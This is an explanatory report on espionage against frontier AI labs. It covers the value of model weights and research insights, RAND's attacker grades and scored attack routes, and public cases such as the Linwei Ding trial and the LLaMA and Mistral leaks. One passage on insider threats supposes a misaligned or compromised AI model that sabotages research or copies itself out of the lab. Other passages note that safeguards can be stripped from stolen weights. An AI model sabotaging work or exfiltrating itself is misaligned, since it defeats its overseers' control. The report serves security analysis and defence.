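# Espionage against frontier AI labs and the protection of model weights

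## What a frontier AI lab has that is worth stealing

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Their finished models and research know-how cost billions of dollars to produce, but stealing a copy of either would cost far less. Much of the vocabulary for discussing that risk comes from RAND, a US research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out what it would take to protect a trained model from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) does the same for the research methods behind such models.

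### What model weights are

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of differing strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how training produces these weights, which nobody writes by hand. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the output when it is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. The trained model consists of a very large file of weights and a much shorter description of the network's layout, called its architecture. Anyone with both, and enough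 computing power, can run the model.

The weights file takes up terabytes because it contains so many numbers. The leading US labs say little about the size of their models, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a near-frontier model in July 2026, and its *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion weights. Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* puts one copy at about 5.56 terabytes at two bytes per weight, a common precision in training. Moonshot distributes the weights at about four bits (half a byte) each, which reduces the file to roughly 1.4 terabytes, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. The model uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one token (a word or part of one), but the selection changes from token to token, so a user still needs the whole file.

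Training is the expensive part. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, using data from the research group Epoch AI, finds that the cost of a frontier run has grown about tenfold since GPT-4. These figures leave out most research computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only some $500 million went into the final runs that produced released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Budgets have grown a great deal since. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's 2026 commitments for computing of all kinds at about $50 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

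Running a finished model (inference) is cheap by comparison. In 2024, RAND put the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens. Raymond (2026), in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要？*, estimated that a practical set-up for Kimi K3 would need 12 to 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips and cost 100 to 200 million yen, on the order of a million dollars, which a state could easily afford but a hobbyist could not.

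Running a stolen model can still be expensive, though. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a token generally falls, while the cost of running frontier-level models on hard benchmarks rises 3- to 18-fold a year because the best results can take far more tokens. Serving many users adds to the cost. Figures compiled by Epoch AI imply that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, against $4.1 billion on training. A thief would need data centres on a similar scale to sell a stolen model to the public, but an intelligence service could run one for a few hundred analysts or hackers with far less hardware.

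### Four things a spy may want

Most frontier labs keep their weights on machines they control and sell access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model and get answers without receiving its weights. Other developers, such as Moonshot, publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A spy can target four things at a lab with a closed model: the weights, the research insights behind them, the model's outputs, and access to a model that the lab does not offer to the public.

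Stolen weights give a thief a working capability at once. RAND names only two other things the thief needs: computing power for inference and the architecture, which the thief might be able to infer from the structure of the weights. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting, adds that the thief could run the model without its developer's safeguards. Some safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, are separate software and are not included in the weights file. Others are built into the weights by post-training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests, but anyone who holds the weights can remove these by modifying the model. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, called the safeguards on downloadable models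 "effectively meaningless". The developer also cannot see how a stolen copy is used. Anthropic detected and banned accounts that had used its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, in part because the requests ran through a system that Anthropic oversees.

The value of stolen weights also depends on which models are already free. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* concedes that K3 trails the most powerful closed models overall, but reports frontier-level results on the company's own tests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind the United States. Anyone equipped to run K3 would therefore gain a lead of roughly that size by stealing a US lab's best weights, and would keep it only until open models caught up. A few months' lead may still be worth a lot to a state that wants the model for hacking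 or weapons work.

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that lets a lab build or run AI models better. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include improvements to training (such as the transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models), post-training and inference. They exclude weights, raw data and anything already public. What counts as secret changes over time because labs decide for themselves what to disclose. For example, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) released the curve of Anthropic's pre-training results over time, data that labs rarely share, to help companies find common measures for pacing development.

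Researchers have estimated how much computing such know-how saves in total. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023 in which the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, close to a threefold saving each year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates a sixfold annual saving. At the higher rate, a developer a year behind on methods would need six times as much computing to build an equally capable model.

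Although a stolen insight does not come with a model to run, the thief can apply it to one generation of models after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a "generative advantage" and give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the post-training method that rewards answers people prefer. A thief who had obtained it before publication could have made every language model they trained afterwards much more usable.

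That advantage requires computing power, data and skilled engineers. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic innovations help little in small training runs and more in large ones. In the paper's invented example, a design that improves efficiency 1.1-fold at one scale improves it fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. The same secret can be nearly worthless to a small firm and very valuable to a big rival, although the small firm might sell it on. The secret may also lose its value as others discover it independently, which takes weeks for some insights and years for others.

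OpenAI's 2024 spending suggests how stolen research could save a well-equipped competitor money. If nine-tenths of research computing goes into work other than the final training runs, much of it to find out what works, a competitor who steals the findings can skip much of that work. Epoch AI concludes that such a competitor could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. The saving seems to be tenfold at most, and a real thief would save much less because it would have to adapt the stolen methods to different chips and data.

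A rival can collect a model's outputs, or answers, in bulk and train its own model on them, a practice known as distillation. The rival gets part of the original's capability, but has to supply a starting model and the computing power to train it.

Restricted access is the easiest of the four for an intruder to lose. Labs run models internally before they release them. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes "helpful-only" variants that researchers use for testing, which lack the public version's guardrails. An intruder who reached one could use it without copying anything. But it would run on the lab's machines, where the lab can log the requests and shut the intruder out once it notices.

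Thieves can get at these things in different ways. Exfiltration is copying data out of a protected system without permission, a term that fits a weights file or code much better than an idea in someone's head. An insider is a person with legitimate access who steals, leaks or helps an outsider. An outsider without such help has to break in, sometimes through a zero-day, which is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed, so even fully updated systems are vulnerable.

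Attackers can break in to commit sabotage as well as theft. They might tamper with a model so that it misbehaves, or put a data centre out of action. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, lists both sabotage and theft among the dangers to data centres. Security specialists class theft as a loss of confidentiality, and sabotage as damage to a system's integrity or availability. Both RAND studies concentrate on confidentiality.

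### Cases at the edge

Experts in the workshop behind Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study said that some of the most transformative insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a casual conversation at a party. Suppose an engineer explains a training trick over drinks and a guest from a rival lab goes home and uses it. No file left any system and the engineer meant no harm, so this was not exfiltration, and most people would hesitate to call it theft. ChinaTalk likewise lists spies who steal secrets separately from ideas that spread from San Francisco house parties. But the lab loses as much as if someone had copied the trick from its servers, and no firewall would have prevented it. If the guest was an intelligence officer who came to draw the engineer out, it was espionage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count leakage together with theft, which seems right for a defender,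 who often can't tell which happened.

Moonshot offers the weights of Kimi K3 for download under a licence. Anyone who downloads them can run the model, alter it and strip its safeguards, just as a thief could with stolen weights. RAND concludes that once a developer has made a model public, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies of it. A spy could still have reason to target an open-weight developer. Moonshot, for example, has not released its complete training data or every part of its training process, according to Digital Trends.

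A rival that distills a model by training on its answers does not obtain the weights file or the lab's own account of its methods, and it may have paid for every answer. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) observes that developers treat distillation as legitimate for making smaller versions of their own models but object when a competitor does it to them. RAND's 2024 study covers distillation only in part, since it includes "mimicry" of weights but sets aside the misuse of legitimate APIs. Whether or not distillation counts as theft, the lab loses some of its lead, but it keeps the exact model to itself and can refuse further queries.

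A stolen password may let a thief use a model but not copy it. The thief can collect the model's outputs but gets no weights and learns little about how the lab built it. Resetting the password ends this access, though the thief keeps any outputs already saved. The theft is more serious if the password belongs to an engineer whose account can also reach the servers that store the weights. The thief then has an insider's access, and the intrusion may be a first step towards exfiltrating the weights.

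### Why RAND put the weights first

One of RAND's two reasons for starting with weights is that they concentrate the value of all the computing, data and algorithmic improvement that went into training. Someone who steals the weights can skip those inputs, all of which they would need to reproduce the weights from scratch.

The other reason is that weights are easier to defend than the alternatives. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and many researchers and engineers have to know it. Training data often come from public sources or commercial sellers, so the lab never had exclusive control of them. The weights sit in one file of terabytes, which IAPS notes no one can memorise, and which is hard to move unobserved. Many people and programs use that file, but few need to read it in full, so a lab can put it behind an interface that lets them run the model but resists copying.

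This argument concerns where protection is most practicable, and it does not establish that weights are a lab's most valuable secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider certain insights more strategically valuable, in some respects, than any single model, because those insights confer the ability to build frontier AI. They still treat weight security as the foundation, because access to the weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them. A lab that wants to protect its insights therefore has to secure its models and then add further measures.

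Commercial use makes even the weights harder to guard than their size suggests. Customers expect a model to answer at any hour, usually through an API, so a lab that sells this service has to keep the weights on the machines that produce the answers and cannot store the only copy offline.

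## Who the attackers are and the routes they could take

A lab cannot protect its weights against everyone, so it has to decide whom to protect them from. That decision is the core of a threat model, which describes what a defender holds, who might want it and how they could get it. *Threat modeling*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, defines the exercise as a form of risk assessment that models both how someone might attack a particular asset, such as a computer system or a set of data, and how its owner might defend it.

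*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a threat model. The draft was written for a task force that includes security staff from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre operators. The attacker is a state operation with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. It may want to steal, tamper with or disable a lab's most capable models, the research and software behind them, or the models' inputs and outputs. It might start with a disloyal employee, a compromised component or a break-in. The threat model is mainly meant for a lab that is close to automating AI research, because other states would badly want its models. A start-up that sells a customer-service chatbot and worries about extortion gangs would need a different threat model and could make do with much cheaper protection.

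### Five grades of attack

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* grades attacks by operational capacity (OC), meaning the people, time, money and existing advantages behind them. Its figures are upper limits for a single operation.

| Grade | People and time | Budget | What the attackers start with | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill, several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
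| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools and servers | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have far less money and skill but significant access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
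| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with varied skills, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the ability to intercept communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states prize most |

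A grade describes an operation, so the same attacker can work at several grades. A capable hacker group that sends the same malicious email to thousands of firms is working at OC2, but it may reach OC3 when it spends months on one target. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. This is consistent with a newspaper report, cited by RAND, that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. OC5 covers the few operations a state cares about most.

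The OC4 budget of $10 million, spread over 100 people for a year, comes to $100,000 each, which would barely cover salaries. It can be enough because the state has already paid for its tools, networks and collection of software flaws. For the same reason, RAND warns against judging a system's safety by what it would cost to develop an attack from scratch. A state that has already bought a way into a popular web browser can reuse it for very little.

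Whether a lab faces an OC5 attack therefore depends largely on how badly some state wants what the lab has. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* says China might want US labs' unreleased models because they could strengthen Chinese hacking of US infrastructure and speed up Chinese AI research. Chinese developers could also distill them into smaller models that need fewer of the chips under US export restrictions. These motives are plausible, but they don't establish that a lab's weights are among the few targets on which Beijing would spend $1 billion and several years.

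### Nine kinds of route

An attack vector is one distinct route an attacker can use to advance toward a target. RAND lists 38 that could help someone steal model weights. It included a vector if it found evidence that attackers had used it successfully in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts said attackers already use it in secret. The vectors fall into nine categories, and most apply to any organisation with secrets to protect.

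Running unauthorised code means making a machine carry out an attacker's commands, usually through a flaw in its software. The flaw does not have to be a zero-day. Attackers got into the password manager LastPass through a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a fix became available.

An attacker with stolen credentials can log in. Attackers usually get this access through social engineering, tricking people into giving up a password or approving a login. A loose group called Lapsus$, some of whose members were teenagers, used such tricks to reach sensitive information at Microsoft and Nvidia.

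Some attackers weaken the access system itself, which includes the encryption and the software that decides who may see what. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the encryption in its products. Others bypass the main defences through another way in that someone has left open. A thief stole a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept personal data on 17.5 million veterans and service members. A lab could make a similar mistake by forgetting a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training) on an unmonitored server.

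The AI-specific routes RAND identifies go through the models or the software used to build them. In one case, someone slipped a malicious package into a pre-release version of PyTorch, a common toolkit for building AI models, and it stole sensitive data from the machines it infected. This category also includes distillation and model extraction, in which an attacker tries to work out the weights from the answers to many queries.

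Another category covers access to data or networks that outsiders should not be able to reach. It includes wiretaps, side channels and attacks on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet. People still carry files in and out of air-gapped networks, often on USB sticks. The security company ESET identified 17 families of malware that had used USB devices to attack such networks over 15 years, and suspected states of being behind all of them. Side channels are physical signs of a computer's activity. A running computer gives off heat, sound and radio signals and draws varying amounts of power, and an attacker who measures these can sometimes infer the secrets it is processing.

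Physical attacks range from stealing a laptop to a military takeover. At Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, thieves posing as overnight janitors installed devices that recorded what staff typed. Attackers can also get in through a supplier, which is called a supply chain attack. Hackers used a login they had stolen from a subcontractor to enter the US Office of Personnel Management, which held tens of millions of security-clearance forms.

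In human intelligence operations, attackers bribe, persuade or blackmail employees, or send an agent to apply for a job. Cuba recruited Ana Montes through her opposition to US policy in Central America, and she spied for it inside US intelligence for well over a decade. RAND points out that a recruiter can lie about who they work for. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might pass documents to what looks like a campaign to slow it down. The lie makes recruitment easier, and safer for the recruiter, because an employee who reports the approach cannot name the real sponsor.

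### How RAND scored the routes

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government security specialists, six security industry specialists, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier labs and two insider threat specialists. They estimated how feasible each attack vector was for each grade of attacker, then commented on RAND's draft scores and debated them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are RAND's judgement of the experts' central view rather than an average.

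Each score from 1 to 5 represents the chance that a single operation succeeds. A 1 means up to 20 per cent, a 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to a 5, which means more than 80 per cent. The experts assumed that the target was an average technology company with only the security that everyone has, plus any particular defence the vector is aimed at, such as tamper-resistant hardware. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. The score also takes into account the attacker's willingness to take the risk.

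The table gives the scores for one vector from each category.

| Category (number of vectors) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised code (4) | Using a flaw that already has a fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Stolen credentials (4) | Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Weakened access system (4) | Deliberate backdoor in a security product | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
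| Bypassing security (3) | Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific routes (5) | Compromising AI software or hardware before the lab uses it | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access to data or isolated networks (3) | Reaching an air-gapped network | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Physical entry (7) | Direct access to a sensitive machine | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Supply chain (3) | A vendor that holds the lab's information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
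| Human intelligence (5) | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Amateurs score above 1 on ten of the 38 vectors. They score 3 on social engineering, which means a hobbyist with $1,000 has roughly even odds of making some progress against an ordinary company. An OC5 operation, the most capable category, scores 5 on twenty vectors, including all five in human intelligence.

RAND counts eight vectors that are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, although nine rows of its published table fit that description. The nine are the deliberate backdoor, model extraction, side channels, defeating electronic locks and cameras, breaking into tamper-resistant hardware, armed break-in, military takeover, placing an agent among job candidates, and gaining leverage over the whole company, for instance as an investor. A lab can leave these aside only if it is planning for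 criminals and insiders but not for states.

"Infeasible" is an imprecise term for a score of 1. If an attack has a 20 per cent chance of working, five independent attempts have about a two-in-three chance of producing at least one success. RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the odds, and a state that can run over 100 operations a year can try the same attack repeatedly.

### How the routes combine

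Real campaigns typically combine several vectors from different categories, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. The Stuxnet operation, which aimed to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme rather than steal from it, used at least four zero-days. According to press reports that RAND cites, it also involved front companies, attacks on five vendors and a mechanic who carried in a USB device.

An attack on a lab could combine several ordinary methods. Suppose a foreign intelligence service breaks into a small firm that maintains some of the lab's systems, and uses the firm's login to enter the lab's network. It then steals the credentials of someone with wider access, and with these finds a copy of the weights that a research team made for testing and left on a lightly guarded server. The attackers have used the supply chain, stolen credentials and a bypass to reach the weights without touching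 the lab's best-protected machines. They still have to get terabytes of data out unnoticed.

RAND's scores give a rough idea of how much an attacker's capability matters here. For an OC4 operation, the vendor step scores 3, while expanding access and finding a less secure copy each score 5. Multiplying the midpoints of those bands (50, 90 and 90 per cent) gives about a 40 per cent chance of completing all three steps. The same calculation gives about 14 per cent for OC3 and under 1 per cent for an amateur.

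RAND does not multiply its scores, and there are good reasons not to trust the result of doing so as a forecast. The scores already allow for an attacker's ability to carry out preparatory attacks, so multiplying them counts some of the difficulty twice. An attacker who fails with one vendor can also try another vendor, or a bribe. Both of these make the estimate too low, but a frontier lab ought to be harder to steal from than an average technology company, which would make it too high. The gap between the grades is probably more reliable than any of the three figures.

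A lab could stop the attack in this example at any of its three steps, and deleting the stray copy would probably be easiest. But that would not protect the weights from an engineer who has legitimate access and takes a bribe. RAND concludes that extra spending on one category does not make up for a gap in another.

### Where the experts agreed and disagreed

The experts largely agreed about the cyberattacks that security teams see every week and about what attackers up to OC3 can do. They also agreed that insiders are a serious danger. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that participants in the later workshop on research secrets ranked human intelligence as the highest-priority threat.

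The experts disagreed much more about the supply chain, physical entry, human intelligence and access to isolated networks. RAND notes that these subjects get less academic study, or involve methods that few attackers use. So the experts could agree that insiders matter a great deal but disagree about how feasible it is to bribe, blackmail or plant one. They also disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 than about less capable attackers.

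Experts disagree sharply about the threat from side channels. Many think it infeasible to leak a whole model this way, because the file is enormous and side channels carry little data. But an encryption key is tiny, and a thief who recovers the right one may be able to decrypt the weights. RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with equipment costing $3,000. It is unclear how often anyone does this outside a laboratory, and experts' views seem to depend on their background. In the work on research secrets, some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that defences such as shielding rooms against stray signals were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought them essential against states. Public evidence can't settle whether the intelligence specialists know of attacks that the others have never seen or are carrying over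 habits from places where cost mattered less.

The experts were also divided over whether states have access to zero-days at scale. A lab with several layers of defence can survive an attacker with two zero-days, because the attacker will probably use them up before getting through every layer. An attacker with 50 may be able to defeat every layer, including the monitoring software that should raise the alarm. One reason RAND gives for taking this seriously is that Chinese law requires people who find zero-days to report them to the state before they tell the software's maker. RAND scores the vector 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

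Most experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible the AI-specific routes were. Their views on model extraction ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. RAND marked all five AI-specific vectors, along with social engineering and password cracking, as liable to change very rapidly. The scores date from 2024, and AI tools for attackers have improved considerably since. The score for distillation, only 2 for OC4, looks low because US labs have since warned the authorities about sophisticated distillation by rivals.

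### Weaknesses of the method

RAND's scale combines money, skill, staff, infrastructure and access into a single number, which fits insiders poorly. OC3 includes both a disgruntled researcher who has no budget but can already open the weights file and a ten-person criminal gang that has $1 million and no way in. RAND groups them because defending against either costs about the same, though it admits that the defences only partly overlap. It then scores OC3 on each attack according to whichever member of the group is best at it. The OC3 column therefore describes an attacker with a gang's tools and an employee's access, which a lab may never face unless a gang recruits an employee.

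An alternative to RAND's single scale is to assess each of an attacker's attributes separately. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes attackers by technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang designed the scheme to describe people who might misuse open-weight models, so someone studying theft would have to add an attribute for access to the victim. The scheme would describe the lone researcher much better than "OC3" does. But even with only three tiers per attribute, six attributes give 729 possible attackers, and no lab can write a security plan for each. RAND wanted grades that labs and governments could match to rising levels of protection, and a single crude scale is easier to use for that. A lab could use RAND's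 grades to set its overall security target and separate profiles to check for attackers the grades describe badly.

Evidence is also weakest for the most serious attacks. Many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. States can also be years ahead of public research. Academics published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful code-breaking technique, in the late 1980s, but IBM had discovered it by 1974 and the US National Security Agency already knew of it. A list built from published cases would miss such methods, so RAND also accepted testimony and thinks its assessments may be too low.

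Other factors could make the OC5 scores too high. RAND disregarded expert claims that existing evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that an attack is infeasible when cases of it exist. A single public case can refute that kind of claim, but almost no public evidence can refute an expert who says that a state has a secret capability. Some of the people involved also defend against these attacks for a living. Irregular's page *Securing AI Model Weights* lists the AI security company's chief executive, Dan Lahav, as a co-author of the study. None of this shows that the OC5 scores are too high, but they depend more on trust than the OC1 scores do.

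The scale also measures human attackers, but Thiergart and colleagues add AI models to the list of possible insiders, since a misaligned or compromised model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out. Such a model needs no budget and may already be running on the machines that hold the weights. The researchers expect many of the defences against states to also work against it, but their first draft contains no measures specific to it.

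RAND mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret. A lab's own government can openly use its legal authority to demand access, or persuade the lab's leaders to grant it. RAND gives the example of US border officers who detained a NASA employee and pressed him to let them search his work phone. In Myanmar, on the day of the 2021 coup, soldiers entered data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint. RAND's score of 2 for a military takeover by an OC5 attacker makes sense for a foreign army, but is of little use for judging the risk from a domestic one. Firewalls and guards are of limited use against an authority that can order the lab to remove them, so protection has to come mainly from courts, legislatures and the terms on which a lab cooperates with the state. Labs also need that cooperation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they lack the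 classified threat intelligence that governments hold, and RAND expects that full protection against OC5 would probably require help from the national security community.

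## Thefts and intrusions on the public record

RAND's scores rest largely on what experts believe attackers could do. The public record of what attackers have done is much thinner, and it contains no proven theft of a closed frontier model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Reuters wrote of "few" known cases, rather than none, around 30 September 2026, when Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, questioned five AI companies. That wording may allow for two episodes in which model weights leaked after their developers had shared them with outsiders. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report on Chinese AI models on 20 November, and none of its five headline findings concerns stolen weights. In one of them, the committee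 complains about distillation, saying that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

The main public cases differ in what left the company, who took it and how well outsiders can check the story.

| Case | What the person obtained | Who | Evidence | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Designs and software for AI supercomputers | An employee, Linwei Ding | Jury verdict; appeals pending | Private gain proven, intent to benefit China not |
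| OpenAI, early 2023 | Staff discussions of AI designs | An outside hacker | Press report citing insiders | None known; OpenAI believed the hacker acted alone |
| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | Full weights | Unknown | The files themselves | None known |
| Mistral, January 2024 | Compressed weights of an older model | A customer's employee | Confirmation by Mistral's chief executive | None known |
| xAI, 2025 | Allegedly source code and business secrets | Former employees | Claims in civil suits | None alleged |
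| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of a restricted model | An online group that included a contractor | Demonstration to a news outlet | None known |

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and had access to confidential material on the data centres where Google trains and runs large AI models. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, he copied files from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. News reports give different totals because the prosecutors' count grew. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that prosecutors first cited more than 500 files, then more than 1,000 unique files in a later indictment, and that the evidence ran to more than 2,000 pages.

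According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the files described Google's custom AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a specialised network card. None of the trade secrets in the case was a trained model, so a competitor who obtained them would still have had to build the system and train its own model.

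Ding was meanwhile building a career in China that he hid from Google. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a start-up called Rongshu, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's identification card to make it look as if he was at the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

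According to the original indictment of March 2024, Google first questioned Ding in December 2023, after he had uploaded more files while in China. He said he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the material. Google later learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then reviewed his network activity and discovered the earlier uploads, which had begun more than a year and a half before.

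Prosecutors charged Ding with theft of trade secrets and economic espionage. Theft of trade secrets covers theft for private gain and carries up to 10 years in prison per count. Economic espionage carries up to 15, and requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Ding argued before trial that the economic espionage law could not apply because no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Courthouse News reported that Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that argument because the statute does not require a state to have been involved in the theft.

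At trial, the defence argued that the documents were not trade secrets and that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. His lawyer complained that the government was asking jurors to speculate, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. On 29 January 2026, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The Justice Department called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

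On 20 August, less than seven months after that conviction, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He had upheld the trade-secret verdicts in June, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). He based the acquittal on timing. The charged copying took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but the government's evidence of a state connection included Ding's application to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai in late 2023. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's view that by then Ding had formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Chhabria saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the state, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone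 who did.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. Chhabria thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for a "systematic, brazen effort". The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also repay more than $189,000. He was fined $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today.

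The Justice Department has appealed to restore the espionage verdicts, and Ding has appealed his remaining convictions. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. The department said that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies having invested. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry denies that the country's AI achievements have anything to do with stolen secrets. Sanctions do not require proof beyond reasonable doubt, so they add little to what the trial established.

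The Ding case is by far the best-documented theft from a leading AI developer, but it does not show that China directed anyone to steal. State direction remains possible despite the acquittal, which means only that the evidence for one period fell short of a criminal standard. Whether China directed the theft may matter less to Google than to a court. If Zhisuan had succeeded, it could have sold a copy of Google's system to Chinese state bodies that had never asked for the theft.

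### Weights that leaked after their owners shared them

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, in February 2023. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed to use them only for non-commercial work. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and copies spread too widely for Meta to recall them. Nobody has publicly established who did it. The question mattered much less after July 2023, when Meta published the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

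A model from the French company Mistral also leaked in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, under the name "miqu". Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Within days, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps an owner recognise a file. Mensch seemed more amused than alarmed and suggested that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral.

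These are the clearest public cases of weights escaping a developer's control, though whether they count as theft depends on the definition. In both, the developer had already sent copies to outsiders, so nobody had to break into its servers. The cases therefore provide little evidence of how hard it would be to steal a model that a lab keeps on its own machines. They show that once a lab gives the file to dozens or hundreds of recipients, the file's security depends on the least careful of them.

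### Intrusions that stopped short of the weights

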